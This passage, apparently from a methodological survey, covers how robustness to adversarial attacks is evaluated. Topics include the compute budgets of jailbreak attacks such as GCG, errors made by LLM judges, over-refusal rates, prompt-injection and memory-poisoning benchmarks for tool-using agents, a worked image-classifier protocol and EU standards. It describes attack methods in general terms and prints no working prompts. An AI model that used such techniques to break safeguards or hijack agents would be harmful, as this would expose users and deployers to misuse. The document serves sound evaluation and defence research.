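Attempts also differ in how much computation they need. Beyer and colleagues estimate that GCG, a common gradient-based attack, needs about 256,000 forward passes through the model for each request at its default settings. An attack that uses a second language model to rewrite the prompt needs up to 60 replies from each of the two models, or 120 in total. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes one pass, so replies of 500 tokens would require up to about 60,000 passes. Counting only the prompts submitted for a final verdict would leave out most of this computation.

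*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the budget in arithmetic operations instead. Running a model takes roughly 2 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens) operations, so processing 250 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 4 trillion. The paper plots success rate against computation and reports how much computation an attack needs to succeed 50% of the time. The table shows results for an attack that wraps requests in ready-made templates, tested on three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

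| Parameters | Success within ten attempts | Operations for 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 99% | 8.2 trillion |
| 3 billion | 98% | 13.4 trillion |
| 7 billion | 94% | 22.8 trillion |

The success rates are close, but the computation nearly triples. Part of that increase comes from running a larger model, because the measure includes the target's own computation. An attacker who uses a free chatbot does not pay for that computation. Computation is most informative for comparing attacks on one model, or on models of the same size.

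The choice of attack still matters. Extra safety training of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model lowered the prompt-rewriting attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%. Testing with only one of these attacks would have led to a confident conclusion about the training that the other attack's results contradict.

The defender's computation also matters, since many models now reason at length before they answer. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), from OpenAI, varied both the attacker's effort and the amount of reasoning the model did. More reasoning improved robustness in many of the tests but not all. An attack success rate for a reasoning model is hard to interpret unless the tester states how much reasoning the model was allowed.

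### Small test sets and unreported settings

Common safety test sets contain 100 to 500 harmful requests, and researchers often use only part of one. Beyer and colleagues list papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 requests, often without explaining the selection.

If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the measured rate is 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. Two attacks with rates of 50% and 60% on separate sets of 150 requests would not differ significantly. A margin of two percentage points either way would require about 2,400 requests. Running both attacks on the same requests and comparing them case by case makes a difference easier to detect, because some requests are easier than others for every attack. The interval accounts only for chance in which requests are in the set. Randomness in the replies and a poor match between the test set and real misuse add further uncertainty.

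Technical settings that papers seldom report can matter as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six ways that a careful researcher might have chosen. They counted a request as broken if any step of the search produced a successful prompt.

| Setup | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Prompt format recommended by Meta, the model's developer | 77% |
| Default prompt format of the Hugging Face software library | 85% |
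| Different rule for excluding unusable tokens | 78% |
| Characters outside the basic English set allowed | 73% |
| Model's numbers stored in 8 bits instead of 16 | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

A system prompt is an instruction placed before the user's message. Among the five setups that keep one, the rate ranges from 71% to 85%, a gap as wide as many reported improvements. On 100 requests, a rate of 77% has a margin of error of about eight points, so the smallest differences could be due to chance, but the fall to 47% is far too large to be. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling a single invisible space in the target text reduced GCG's success rate by 28%.

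A defence will also look stronger than it is if it was trained on the same requests or target phrases that the attack uses. Beyer and colleagues describe a model trained against GCG that also resists similar attacks but remains vulnerable to one that rewrites the prompt without relying on a fixed target phrase. They recommend separate training and test sets, with new test requests at regular intervals.

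The measurement studies also give reasons for using small test sets. Attacks on language models are expensive to run, and 50 requests are enough to show that an attack which nearly always works is dangerous. A well-chosen set of 100 questions can also reproduce a model's score on a general knowledge test of more than 15,000. These arguments hold for large effects, but they do not justify a small test set when a paper claims that its defence is five points better than the last one.

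### How reliable the judges are

Someone or something has to decide whether an answer counts as harmful. Early studies searched for stock phrases of refusal and counted every other answer as a success. Most now use a judge, which is usually another language model. A judge has two error rates: the share of harmful answers it catches (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of harmless answers it wrongly flags (the false positive rate, FPR). If the true success rate is s, the expected measured rate is

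TPR × s + FPR × (1 − s)

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that researchers should report a judge's errors separately for each model and each attack. In their example, two models both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. For the first model, the judge catches 76% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones, so the measured rate of harmful answers is 46%. For the second, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the measured rate is 60% and the model looks considerably less safe than the first.

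Beyer and colleagues had two popular judges grade more than 5 million answers. The gap between the success rates they gave varied by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models, although the four models in that comparison were all versions of the same model.

Repeated attempts make a false positive more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, a request that never produces a harmful answer still has a 63% chance of being counted as a successful attack within 100 attempts.

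#### The 2026 human audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels under the conditions of a real attack study. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench, a common test set. People labelled only the answers that a first judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers and paid annotators labelled 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The annotators first had to pass a ten-question quiz, and in a check of 90 assignments, the researchers agreed with 95% of their decisions on whether an answer was harmful.

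People judged 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful (22%) and 5,205 harmless (78%), according to the published counts. The paper reverses the two percentages, but it also reports that the number of answers decreases as the harm grade rises, which fits the counts.

Four other judges then graded a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average they did only slightly better. The HarmBench judge was right on 45% of one model's answers to plain requests and 58% of another's. Changing the threshold for flagging an answer did not solve the problem, and neither did combining judges, because they often agreed on the wrong verdict.

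The audit included only answers that one judge had already marked as successful attacks, so it left out the plain refusals that are easy to grade. Its figures therefore do not show that judges' verdicts are close to random on answers in general. Agreement was much higher in two other checks that used different samples.

| Study | Answers compared | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) | 270 drawn at random within strata | 86.7% |
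| *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) | 132 clear cases, from a sample with extra cases on which judges disagreed | 78% and 77% for two judges |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | 2,746 that another judge had flagged | slightly above 50% |

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reports a false positive rate of 3.7%, meaning that the judge wrongly flagged 3.7% of all 270 answers. As a share of only the harmless answers, the rate is about 13%. At that rate, an attack with many attempts would produce many false successes.

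The errors greatly changed the success rates in the 2026 audit. Its researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people confirmed as harmful. If an attack gets a flagged answer for 80% of requests and the precision is 30%, the corrected rate is 24%. In their main example, the attack that drew many random samples had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. Human graders did not consistently rate the answers as more harmful when the attacks were optimised further.

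This correction can be too large because it assumes each request has only one flagged answer. If a request has five, each with an independent 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%, and the corrected rate would be about 67% instead of 24%. The audit advises collecting several flagged answers per request before declaring success. The correction also can only lower the rate, because nobody labelled the answers that StrongREJECT passed as safe, and some of those may have been harmful.

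The audit produced two datasets. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. The paper gives the original figure as both 53% and 57%. Some of the gain may be luck, because the researchers selected the requests using the same answers on which they measured it. With only 41 requests, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. JudgeStressTest, meant for testing new judges, contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges graded correctly.

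Beyer and colleagues recommend that each new attack or defence include a human check of about 100 answers, and that papers report results from more than one judge. The human check is the more valuable of the two because the audit found that judges share mistakes.

### Partial answers and unnecessary refusals

Many answers are neither a refusal nor full help. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two raters gave 108 of 240 answers the final label "ambiguous or partial", though many difficult cases were deliberately included in the sample. The 2026 audit used a scale from 1 (explicit refusal) through 3 (partial help with strong caveats) to 5 (full compliance), and counted scores of 3 and above as harmful.

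The threshold can determine which model looks safer. For example, model A might give 20 answers at level 5 and 80 at level 1, while model B gives 40 at level 3 and 60 at level 1.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, level 3 and above | 20% | 40% |
| Success rate, level 4 and above | 20% | 0% |
| Mean level | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Publishing the number of answers at each level avoids the problem and takes no extra work. Even a full scale may not measure danger, because the audit's graders scored the model's willingness to comply, and instructions that would never work could still get a 5. Rando and colleagues write that non-experts also struggle to tell whether a dangerous recipe is correct.

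A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0% but is useless. Robustness figures therefore need to be reported with the over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Good test questions for over-refusal sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to stab a balloon. Requests that could serve a harmful purpose, such as help writing a realistic phishing email to learn the warning signs, are less suitable because the developer may have intended the model to refuse them.

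According to Beyer and colleagues, the best-known set of unambiguous questions, XSTest, is small, while a larger set, CoCoNot, has 1,306 similar examples that studies of defences had not yet used. Many papers on defences report only general ability tests, which contain few questions that an overcautious model would refuse. Measuring over-refusal takes one reply per question and no attack, so the computation required is not a good reason to omit it.

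### Agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for example to read email, search a database or send payments. The attacker's goal is usually an action, which a program can check in the agent's records without judging any text. *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used benchmark with 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
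- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent can complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's, for instance by stopping halfway, so the last two figures need not add up to 100%.

Other benchmarks use "attack success" for different events. According to *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), it can mean that the agent wrote a forbidden text, chose a malicious tool, disclosed information or changed an outside system. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a review of multi-agent systems, warns that a 60% attack success rate may therefore measure different things on two benchmarks.

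Scoring errors can be larger than any effect of a defence. Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, audited one benchmark and found that it counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool the attacker wanted, regardless of what the agent did with the tool. If the user's own task required a database query and the attacker also wanted one, the benchmark counted the agent as compromised even if it ignored the attacker. When Shaw rescored the same 258 runs by checking what each tool call did, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

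The benchmark had also failed to deliver 39 of its 43 injections to the agent but still counted them as attacks. After the corrections, the attack success rate against one open model fell from the reported 62.8% to 0%, even though the model had read the injected text in 41 of the 43 cases. With so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. The injections were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts them to the defence might do better.

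An agent can appear safe because it lacks the skill to reach the malicious text. Suppose an agent faces 100 attacks, gets lost in the app before reaching the text in 40 of them, and obeys the attacker in 15. The attack success rate is 15% over all cases but 25% over the 60 in which the agent reached the text. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate phones, uses the second calculation. Under the first, a more capable agent could appear less safe merely because it reaches the malicious text more often.

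Agents also behave differently from run to run. *DUMA-Bench* (2026) reports the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, the estimate for k = 3 is 56/120, or 47%, because 56 of the 120 possible groups of three trials contain only successes. This is the defender's counterpart to the best-of-N rate, which is the probability that an attacker succeeds at least once in N attempts.

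#### False alarms

Defences for agents often block or remove suspicious content, but they sometimes block legitimate work too. *The Price of Safety* (2026) recounts that one detector's false alarms on AgentDojo cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 69.0% to 41.5%, so the agent lost about two fifths of the tasks it could otherwise complete.

*AutoDojo* (2026) shows why both kinds of figure should be measured with adaptive attacks. On the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a fixed attack succeeded in fewer than 10% of cases without a defence. A detector called PIGuard reduced this to 0.0%, but benign utility fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks that AutoDojo adapted to the detector then succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more than the fixed attack had achieved with no defence.

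*LivePI* (2026) describes a defence with much lower false alarm rates. During 123 ordinary tasks, it sent 0.89% of actions for review and blocked 0.11%. The attack success rate was 0%, but the defence's developers had written seven rules for the risks in their own test environments and then repeated their existing attacks, so this result is little evidence of how the defence would handle attacks that the rules do not anticipate. MetaPI tested defences with attacks that adapt to them, and no defence kept both strong security and strong utility.

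The tolerable false alarm rate depends on how common attacks are. If one task in 10,000 is an attack and a detector wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises about 100 false alarms for each real attack, even if it catches every attack. Shaw also found that the benchmark counted a task as a false rejection when it failed because a file was missing or the model lacked the skill. Removing those cases lowered the false rejection rate from 10.3% to 6.7%. Running the same tasks with the defence switched off shows how many failures the defence did not cause.

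Most agent benchmarks test a single session, although an attacker can plant text in an agent's memory that takes effect weeks later. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. By September, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* included tests of memory compromise and long attacks among 11 benchmarks, but still described their coverage as fragmented. It also warned that an attack that succeeds immediately may leave no lasting effect. A test of persistence therefore has to end the session, start a new one with an innocent task and check whether the agent still acts on the planted text.

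## What a fine-grained evaluation protocol would include

Carlini and colleagues wrote their 2019 guidelines mainly for researchers who test their own defences. The guidelines contain a checklist of common mistakes, each of which had spoiled several earlier evaluations. Many of the items test whether the attack works properly:

- An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step.
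- A larger budget should never lower the success rate, and an unlimited one should raise it to 100%.
- Doubling the number of steps should not produce more adversarial examples.
- White-box attacks should beat random noise, gradient-free attacks and attacks transferred from other models.
- If a defence uses randomness, the attack should succeed once the tester fixes the random choices.

If one of these checks fails, the measured robust accuracy is probably too high. Under the checklist, testers also keep the strongest attack result for each image. Otherwise they may conclude that model A is better under one attack and model B under another, which is not useful if one of the attacks is weak.

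Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mechanically. A worthless defence could meet every item, and some of the strongest defences of the time, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not meet them all. Carlini and colleagues also count only one paper that re-tests existing defences for every ten that propose new ones, so defences are often tested only by their developers.

The checklist mostly assumes a single perturbation type. It recommends rotations, corruptions and random noise for defences claimed to be robust in general. If a developer claims only ℓ2 robustness, a successful ℓ∞ attack is useful research but does not refute the claim. This standard is fair to the developer, but a buyer still needs to know about the weakness.

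Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position Paper* that testing a defence only against the perturbation type it was built for gives a false sense of security. They cite a model trained on ℓ2 perturbations that had 66.65% accuracy against ℓ2 perturbations but 0.76% against spatial ones. They call for research on three problems: resisting several known types at once, resisting types the developer did not plan for, and adapting to new types that appear after release. In the third case, the developer may update the model, but its error rates on clean and attacked inputs must stay below set limits throughout. A single test before release cannot measure that, so an evaluation needs to state when it was done and include a plan for repeating it.

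### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, health care or law enforcement, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) objects that the Act does not specify metrics, acceptable thresholds or which perturbations a system must withstand.

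They argue that anyone who claims a model is robust has to state which aspect of its performance should stay stable and under which changes. They compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. One tested a model that finds kidney cancer in tissue slides against six attacks, each at three strengths. The other trained a model on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both measured how well the model still separated positive from negative cases, but a good result in one study would provide little evidence about the risk examined in the other.

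Tamponi and colleagues propose a general standard for principles and terms, more detailed standards for each field of use, and a regularly updated collection of recommended tests. Companies could suggest tests, so someone independent would have to check that those tests are demanding enough.

#### The state of the standards

The law presumes that a company meets a requirement if it follows the corresponding harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has published in its Official Journal. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for these standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By October 2026 the EU had published only one of the standards, on quality management. Partly because of this delay, the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses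 listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The draft most relevant to attacks, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*, covers cybersecurity and went out for consultation in May 2026. It has clauses on choosing relevant attacks, what the attacker knows and acceptance criteria. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which would exclude a phishing page that leaves out the company's name. Its broader definition of model evasion includes any attack that alters a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs. A company that tested only small perturbations would miss part of what the draft covers.

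The separate standard on robustness is at an earlier stage. The project page for DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the start date. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, to save time, the two bodies will skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation result is positive. Comments from the consultation must then wait for the next version, so weaknesses in a first edition could last for some time.

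The draft international standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025) is closer to a test procedure, although it covers only neural networks and statistical methods. Developers have to specify the perturbations at the start and justify the thresholds they set. They then test each perturbation separately where possible, followed by meaningful combinations. If they break the results down into groups, they have to justify the grouping so that it does not skew the evaluation. The draft also recommends retesting a network when it moves to different hardware, because a change in numerical precision can affect its robustness.

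Until the European standards are ready, Spain's AI supervisory agency (AESIA) offers non-binding guidance. In one example, AESIA (2025) tests a program that detects false reports by randomly changing 5% of the words in each report. This measures robustness to random edits, but an attacker would look for the few words that most affect the program's output. Random edits can also change what a report says, so its original label may no longer be correct.

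### The protocol applied to one classifier

In a hypothetical example of a complete evaluation, an online marketplace uses an image classifier to catch photographs of firearms and knives, which sellers may not offer. The test set has 500 photographs of each. The classifier catches 96% of these photographs when they are unaltered and wrongly flags 2% of photographs of permitted goods.

#### Threat model and perturbation types

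The tester first writes down the threat model. On a marketplace that screens photographs for banned items, for example, the attacker is a seller who wants a banned item to pass as a permitted one. Getting a knife labelled as a firearm does not count as success, because both are banned. The seller may alter the photograph in any way that still lets buyers recognise the item. The seller has no copy of the model, sees only whether the marketplace accepts each photograph, and loses the account after 20 rejections.

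The tester includes crops and rotations as one perturbation type and patches that cover part of the item as another, because a seller could easily make these changes to a photograph. The tester adds ℓ∞ changes as a third type so that readers can compare the classifier with published models. The developer knows about these three types but not about two others, colour shifts and elastic warping. Gilmer and colleagues similarly suggested holding out whole families of transformations.

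#### Validity and budgets

After a first run of the attacks, three people label 100 altered photographs that fooled the classifier for each perturbation type and budget. They label these photographs because Bartoldson and colleagues found that more than a quarter of such images no longer clearly showed the correct class. The highest budget for each type is the largest at which at least 95 of the 100 photographs still show a recognisable banned item, and the protocol also tests two lower budgets.

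Five perturbation types at three budgets require 4,500 labels, which take 12.5 hours at ten seconds each. The check is fairly rough. If five of 100 photographs are invalid, the true share could be from about 2% to 11%.

A minimum-norm attack covers all three ℓ∞ budgets in one run, but the tester may have to run a patch attack separately at each budget.

#### Attacks and convergence

For each perturbation type, the tester runs at least one attack that uses gradients and one that does not, adapting both to the classifier. The tester must also show in the report that the attacks ran for enough steps. For ℓ∞ at the medium budget, for example, the classifier might still classify 76.1% of the photographs correctly after 100 steps, 74.2% after 200 and 74.0% after 400. Going from 200 to 400 steps would then have caused errors on only two more photographs, so further steps would probably find few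 others.

Gradient masking can also produce a flat curve. If a gradient-free attack succeeds on many photographs where the gradient-based attack failed, the tester has to repair the gradient-based attack. The gradient-free attack also needs enough queries. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box attacks at 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries.

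#### Attacker knowledge and cost

The 74.0% figure is for an attacker with full access to the model, which sellers do not have. The report should also give results for an attacker limited to 20 queries and for one who crafts photographs using substitute models.

The choice of substitutes affects the second result. Carlini and colleagues recommend a substitute as similar as possible to the target. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that nobody can test every substitute an attacker might build, and propose using both similar and dissimilar ones. They measure similarity with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs, from 0 to 1. They recommend more than two substitutes, preferably at least five, with at least one scoring about 0.55 or more against the target and at least one scoring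 about 0.35 or less.

Most convolutional networks score between 0.32 and 0.57 when compared with each other, so few candidates would meet either threshold. Cox and Bunzel present no experiments, and it is unclear how much the dissimilar substitutes add. The marketplace tester could measure this. If attacks from the similar substitutes lower the catch rate to 87% and adding the dissimilar ones lowers it to 85%, the dissimilar ones account for 20 more missed photographs.

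The report should also give the attacker's costs in working hours and money, not only in queries.

#### Results before averages

The table shows the percentage of banned items that the classifier still catches. The last two columns break down the medium-budget result by class.

| Perturbation type | Low budget | Medium budget | High budget | Firearms, medium | Knives, medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
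| ℓ∞ | 88 | 74 | 52 | 80 | 68 |
| Crop and rotation | 93 | 89 | 82 | 92 | 86 |
| Patch | 85 | 66 | 41 | 77 | 55 |
| Colour shift (withheld) | 90 | 81 | 70 | 83 | 79 |
| Elastic warping (withheld) | 84 | 58 | 33 | 70 | 46 |
| Caught under all five types | 76 | 43 | 17 | 58 | 28 |

A seller with full access who can choose the best type for each photograph gets 57% of banned items past the classifier, including 72% of the knives, although the average over the five types at the medium budget looks fairly good at 73.6%. The table, unlike the average, would show the marketplace that it should start with knives and warped photographs.

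A fuller report would add the combined attacks that the ISO/IEC draft calls for, such as a crop followed by a patch. It could also add the competitiveness ratio or the area under the robustness curve, but these should come after the plain results because they depend on a reference model or a maximum budget.

#### Uncertainty

Every figure needs a margin of error. For a real case, the most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ in *Adversarial Frontiers* had 66.5% accuracy on 1,000 images. The 95% margin is

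1.96 × √(0.665 × 0.335 / 1,000) = 0.029

or about three percentage points either way. The result for knives in the example rests on only 500 photographs, so its margin is about four points.

Comparisons are more precise when both models face the same images. Suppose a second model has 63.5% robust accuracy. If the two models had separate sets of 1,000 images, the difference of three points would have a margin of about 4.2 points and could easily be due to chance. Now suppose they had the same images, and that 60 survived only with the first model and 30 only with the second. The margin is then

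1.96 × √(60 + 30 − 30² / 1,000) / 1,000 = 0.019

or 1.9 points, so the first model is probably better. This calculation needs the result for every image, which the tester should publish.

These margins cover only the choice of test images, not adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

### What changes for a language model

The order of the steps can stay the same for a language model, but most of the measurements change.

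| Step | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's goal | a wrong label | a forbidden answer or action |
| Perturbation types | pixel changes, rotations, patches | rewording, translation, many-turn attacks, hidden instructions |
| Validity check | people still give the original label | people confirm that the answer is harmful, because automatic judges make many mistakes |
| Budget | size of the change | number of attempts, or computation |
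| Check on the attack | an unlimited budget always succeeds | the attack finds a trigger that the tester planted |
| Breakdown of results | by type, budget and class | by type, number of attempts and kind of harm, with the over-refusal rate |
| Uncertainty | choice of images | choice of requests, random replies and judge errors |

### Objections to a detailed protocol

#### Cost

The largest attack combination in *Adversarial Frontiers* uses 12,000 queries per image. Running it on 1,000 images in each of four norms takes

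12,000 × 1,000 × 4 = 48 million queries

before any spatial changes, patches or human checks. If a computer can process 1,000 queries per second, this takes about 13 hours. At 100 per second, which is more realistic for a large model, it takes five and a half days. Testing 1,000 images from each of ten classes would multiply the cost by ten.

A company about to release a product could manage this, but it could be too much for a small research group that wants to compare 20 versions of a model. Fixed tiers would help. A basic tier might be AutoAttack in one norm, which needed at most about 7,000 queries per image on the models in *Adversarial Frontiers*, or 7 million for 1,000 images. A middle tier could use 4,000 queries per image in each of four norms (16 million in total), plus the perturbation types most relevant to the intended use. The top tier would add the full search, withheld types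 and an outside team that designs attacks for the particular model.

Most developers might stop at the basic tier. Publishing the tier next to every score would at least make this visible. Regulators could require a higher tier where failures do more harm.

The CEN-CENELEC draft is more flexible. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a company may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This keeps costs down, but it also gives the company more freedom to choose a test that its system will pass.

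#### Choosing favourable results

Reporting many results makes it easier for a developer to advertise the best one. The example has 15 combinations of perturbation type and budget. If two models were equally robust and the 15 results were independent, the chance that a given model would trail in all of them would be about 1 in 33,000, so its developer could almost always find a favorable result to advertise. Real results are correlated, which reduces this effect but does not remove it.

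Advance registration would limit this freedom. The developer would publish the threat model, perturbation types, budgets, test images and main metric before the test, and report every registered result afterward. Medical researchers register clinical trials for the same reason.

Testers should still be able to add attacks after registration, because nobody can design an adaptive attack before seeing the defence. As long as the altered images are valid and within the budget, a new attack can only bring the measured robust accuracy closer to the true value. When comparing two models, however, testers have to put similar effort into attacking both, or the less studied one will look better.

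A developer could still run the test in private and register it only after seeing good results. An outside tester who receives the finished model after registration would make this much harder.

#### Losing the single ranking

A single score is easy to understand, and RobustBench has shown that a simple public ranking can attract many entries. A table with dozens of scores often has no overall winner.

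The protocol can still produce a main figure if the tester chooses it for the intended use. For the marketplace, this could be the share of banned items that the classifier catches under all five types at the medium budget, which is 43%. A buyer can also set minimums, such as 50% for every class under each type, and compare only the models that meet them. The example classifier would fail because it scores 46% on warped photographs of knives. Dai and colleagues similarly define success by limits on both clean and robust error.

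Under a fine-grained protocol, different users may rank the same models differently. This makes it harder for researchers to measure the progress of the whole field, so one fixed test should be kept alongside the detailed ones. A universal ranking was never very reliable for choosing a model, since the order changes with the perturbation norm.

#### Training to the test

Once a test is public, developers can train on its perturbations, which raises scores even if robustness to everything else stays the same. ImageNet-UA's ban on training with its core attacks relies on developers' honesty, because the attacks are public.

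Withheld perturbations offer better protection, but only for a limited time. Developers can learn something about the hidden types from every published score, especially if they can submit many versions of a model. The tester could limit submissions, replace some of the hidden types each year and release the old ones for training.

Secrecy also makes results harder to check, so the tester can publish a cryptographic hash of the attack code before the evaluation. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. When the tester later releases the attack code, anyone can confirm that it is the version that produced the scores.

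The report should list withheld perturbation types separately from those the developer claimed to resist, because a developer may object that it cannot prepare for a test it has not seen. A low score on a withheld type does not mean the developer made a false claim, but it shows the buyer a weakness that an attacker could find.
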